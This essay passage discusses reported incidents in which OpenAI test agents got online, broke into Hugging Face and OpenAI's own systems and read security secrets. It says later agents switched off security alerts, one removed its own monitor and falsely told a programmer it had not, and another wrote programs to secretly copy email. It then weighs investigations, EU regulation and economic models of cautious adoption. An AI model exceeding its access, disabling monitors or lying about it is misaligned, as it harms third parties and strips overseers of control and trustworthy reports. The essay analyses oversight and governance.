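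Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents after a security alert on 19 July and linked them to the intrusion the next day, nine days after the attack began. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its own agents were the attackers when it asked for some login details to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

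OpenAI had weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Agents first got online without permission on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour within days, but the people who handled the later alarms didn't know what it meant. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on duty decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI cleaned up a system the agents had compromised and restarted the tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents broke out again two days later and that nobody noticed. Like the engineers who put the Comet back into service, OpenAI's staff made repairs before they understood the problem.

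People could still act once they noticed, but the margin was smaller than the outcome suggests. By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring. These secrets could have helped agents that were trying to avoid being stopped.

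OpenAI then deactivated the model that had done most of the damage and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more powerful models whenever they train or take tests with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it made this judgement already knowing what to look for.

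OpenAI also found a likely cause in the test itself. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now trains models by rewarding them for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible. This is more likely to be useful with the next model than fixing a particular flaw, because the lesson is more general.

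### What went wrong again

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got online again and sent questions to a public chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after its first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI now noticed such an escape in minutes instead of weeks, but it was still slow to stop one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the measures OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient.

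OpenAI paused training again and had its own agents attack its defences, which revealed further flaws. It resumed training on 1 October. On 3 October, an agent on a coding job switched off alerts to the security team, and on 6 October, another removed its own monitor and told a programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

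In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour may come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, an attempt to correct one problem created another.

These incidents support the reply that weaker systems fail first. The agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, and OpenAI learned things that would have been hard to learn any other way. The agents in July also made little effort to hide. They wrote out their reasoning and left messages that investigators could read, and some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. They were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were waiting for a better chance to escape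 control.

The assumption that people will act on what they learn has less support. OpenAI had evidence in May but didn't change much until after a break-in at another company. We also can't infer from the incidents how common patient systems are, because a system waiting for a better moment would not have caused an incident. The agent's denial that it had removed its monitor is a reason to take that possibility more seriously, though a single false statement could also have been a mistake.

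### Who gets to investigate

After an air crash, investigators independent of the airline and manufacturer can demand the wreckage and records. AI has no comparable investigators yet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the missed warnings in May and June or most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

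METR, where two of the three work, has since asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which would also examine whether a developer's remedy would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

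Governments know even less. Three weeks after the intrusion, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it first wrote to developers on 24 August. In November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, still had no overall picture of AI incidents. She said her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

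It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers say that it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Act doesn't cover testing, but does apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the European market. Under the official's reading, regulators could act only after an escape, which would be too late to prevent a large failure, though they could still learn from a small one.

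### Two economic models of waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly society should adopt a new technology while still learning about its dangers. They find that adoption should be slow at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when productivity grows faster.

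A much simpler example shows why. Suppose that using a technology this year brings a benefit of 1, and that there is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful. By next year people will know. If it proves harmful and they have already adopted it, there is an even chance that they can't give it up, and they then suffer damage of 10 times its productivity, *A*. Adopting it now therefore brings expected damage of

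0.1 × 0.5 × 10 × *A* = 0.5 × *A*.

If productivity starts at 1 and rises to 1.5 during the year, the expected damage is 0.75. That is less than the benefit, so people should adopt the technology at once. If productivity rises to 3, the expected damage is 1.5, and they should wait. By waiting, they lose one year's benefit, but if the technology turns out to be safe, they still get all its later benefits.

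The result depends on both of the model's unusual features. If the damage were 10 at every level of productivity, the expected damage would be 0.5 in either case, and growth would make no difference. If people could always give up the technology, they would avoid all the later damage.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he assumes that people discover AI's harms by using it in the real world. Under that assumption, people who wait a year lose a year's benefit and learn nothing more about the harms. Earlier adoption reveals the harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that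 are hard to assess without real use.

The two models differ mainly on whether people can learn about a technology's dangers without adopting it. For AI, the answer depends on the danger. Laboratory tests can't show how chatbots will affect a generation of schoolchildren, which fits Gans's model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face revealed a danger before anyone had adopted them, which fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model better. But OpenAI learned of that danger by running a test that itself did the harm, not by waiting.

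In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than having everyone adopt AI at once. In the example where productivity rises to 3, suppose that using the technology in 2 percent of the economy reveals whether it is harmful. The trial has a benefit of 0.02 and expected damage of 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03. The expected loss is therefore 0.01, and people learn whether the other 98 percent should adopt the technology. The trial is well worth running if waiting would teach them nothing.

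A small trial can reveal only harms that appear on a small scale. A trial in ten schools could show within a year whether an AI tutor teaches fractions badly, but not what happens when every school in the country relies on the same tutor. Similarly, testing ten refrigerators could not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.
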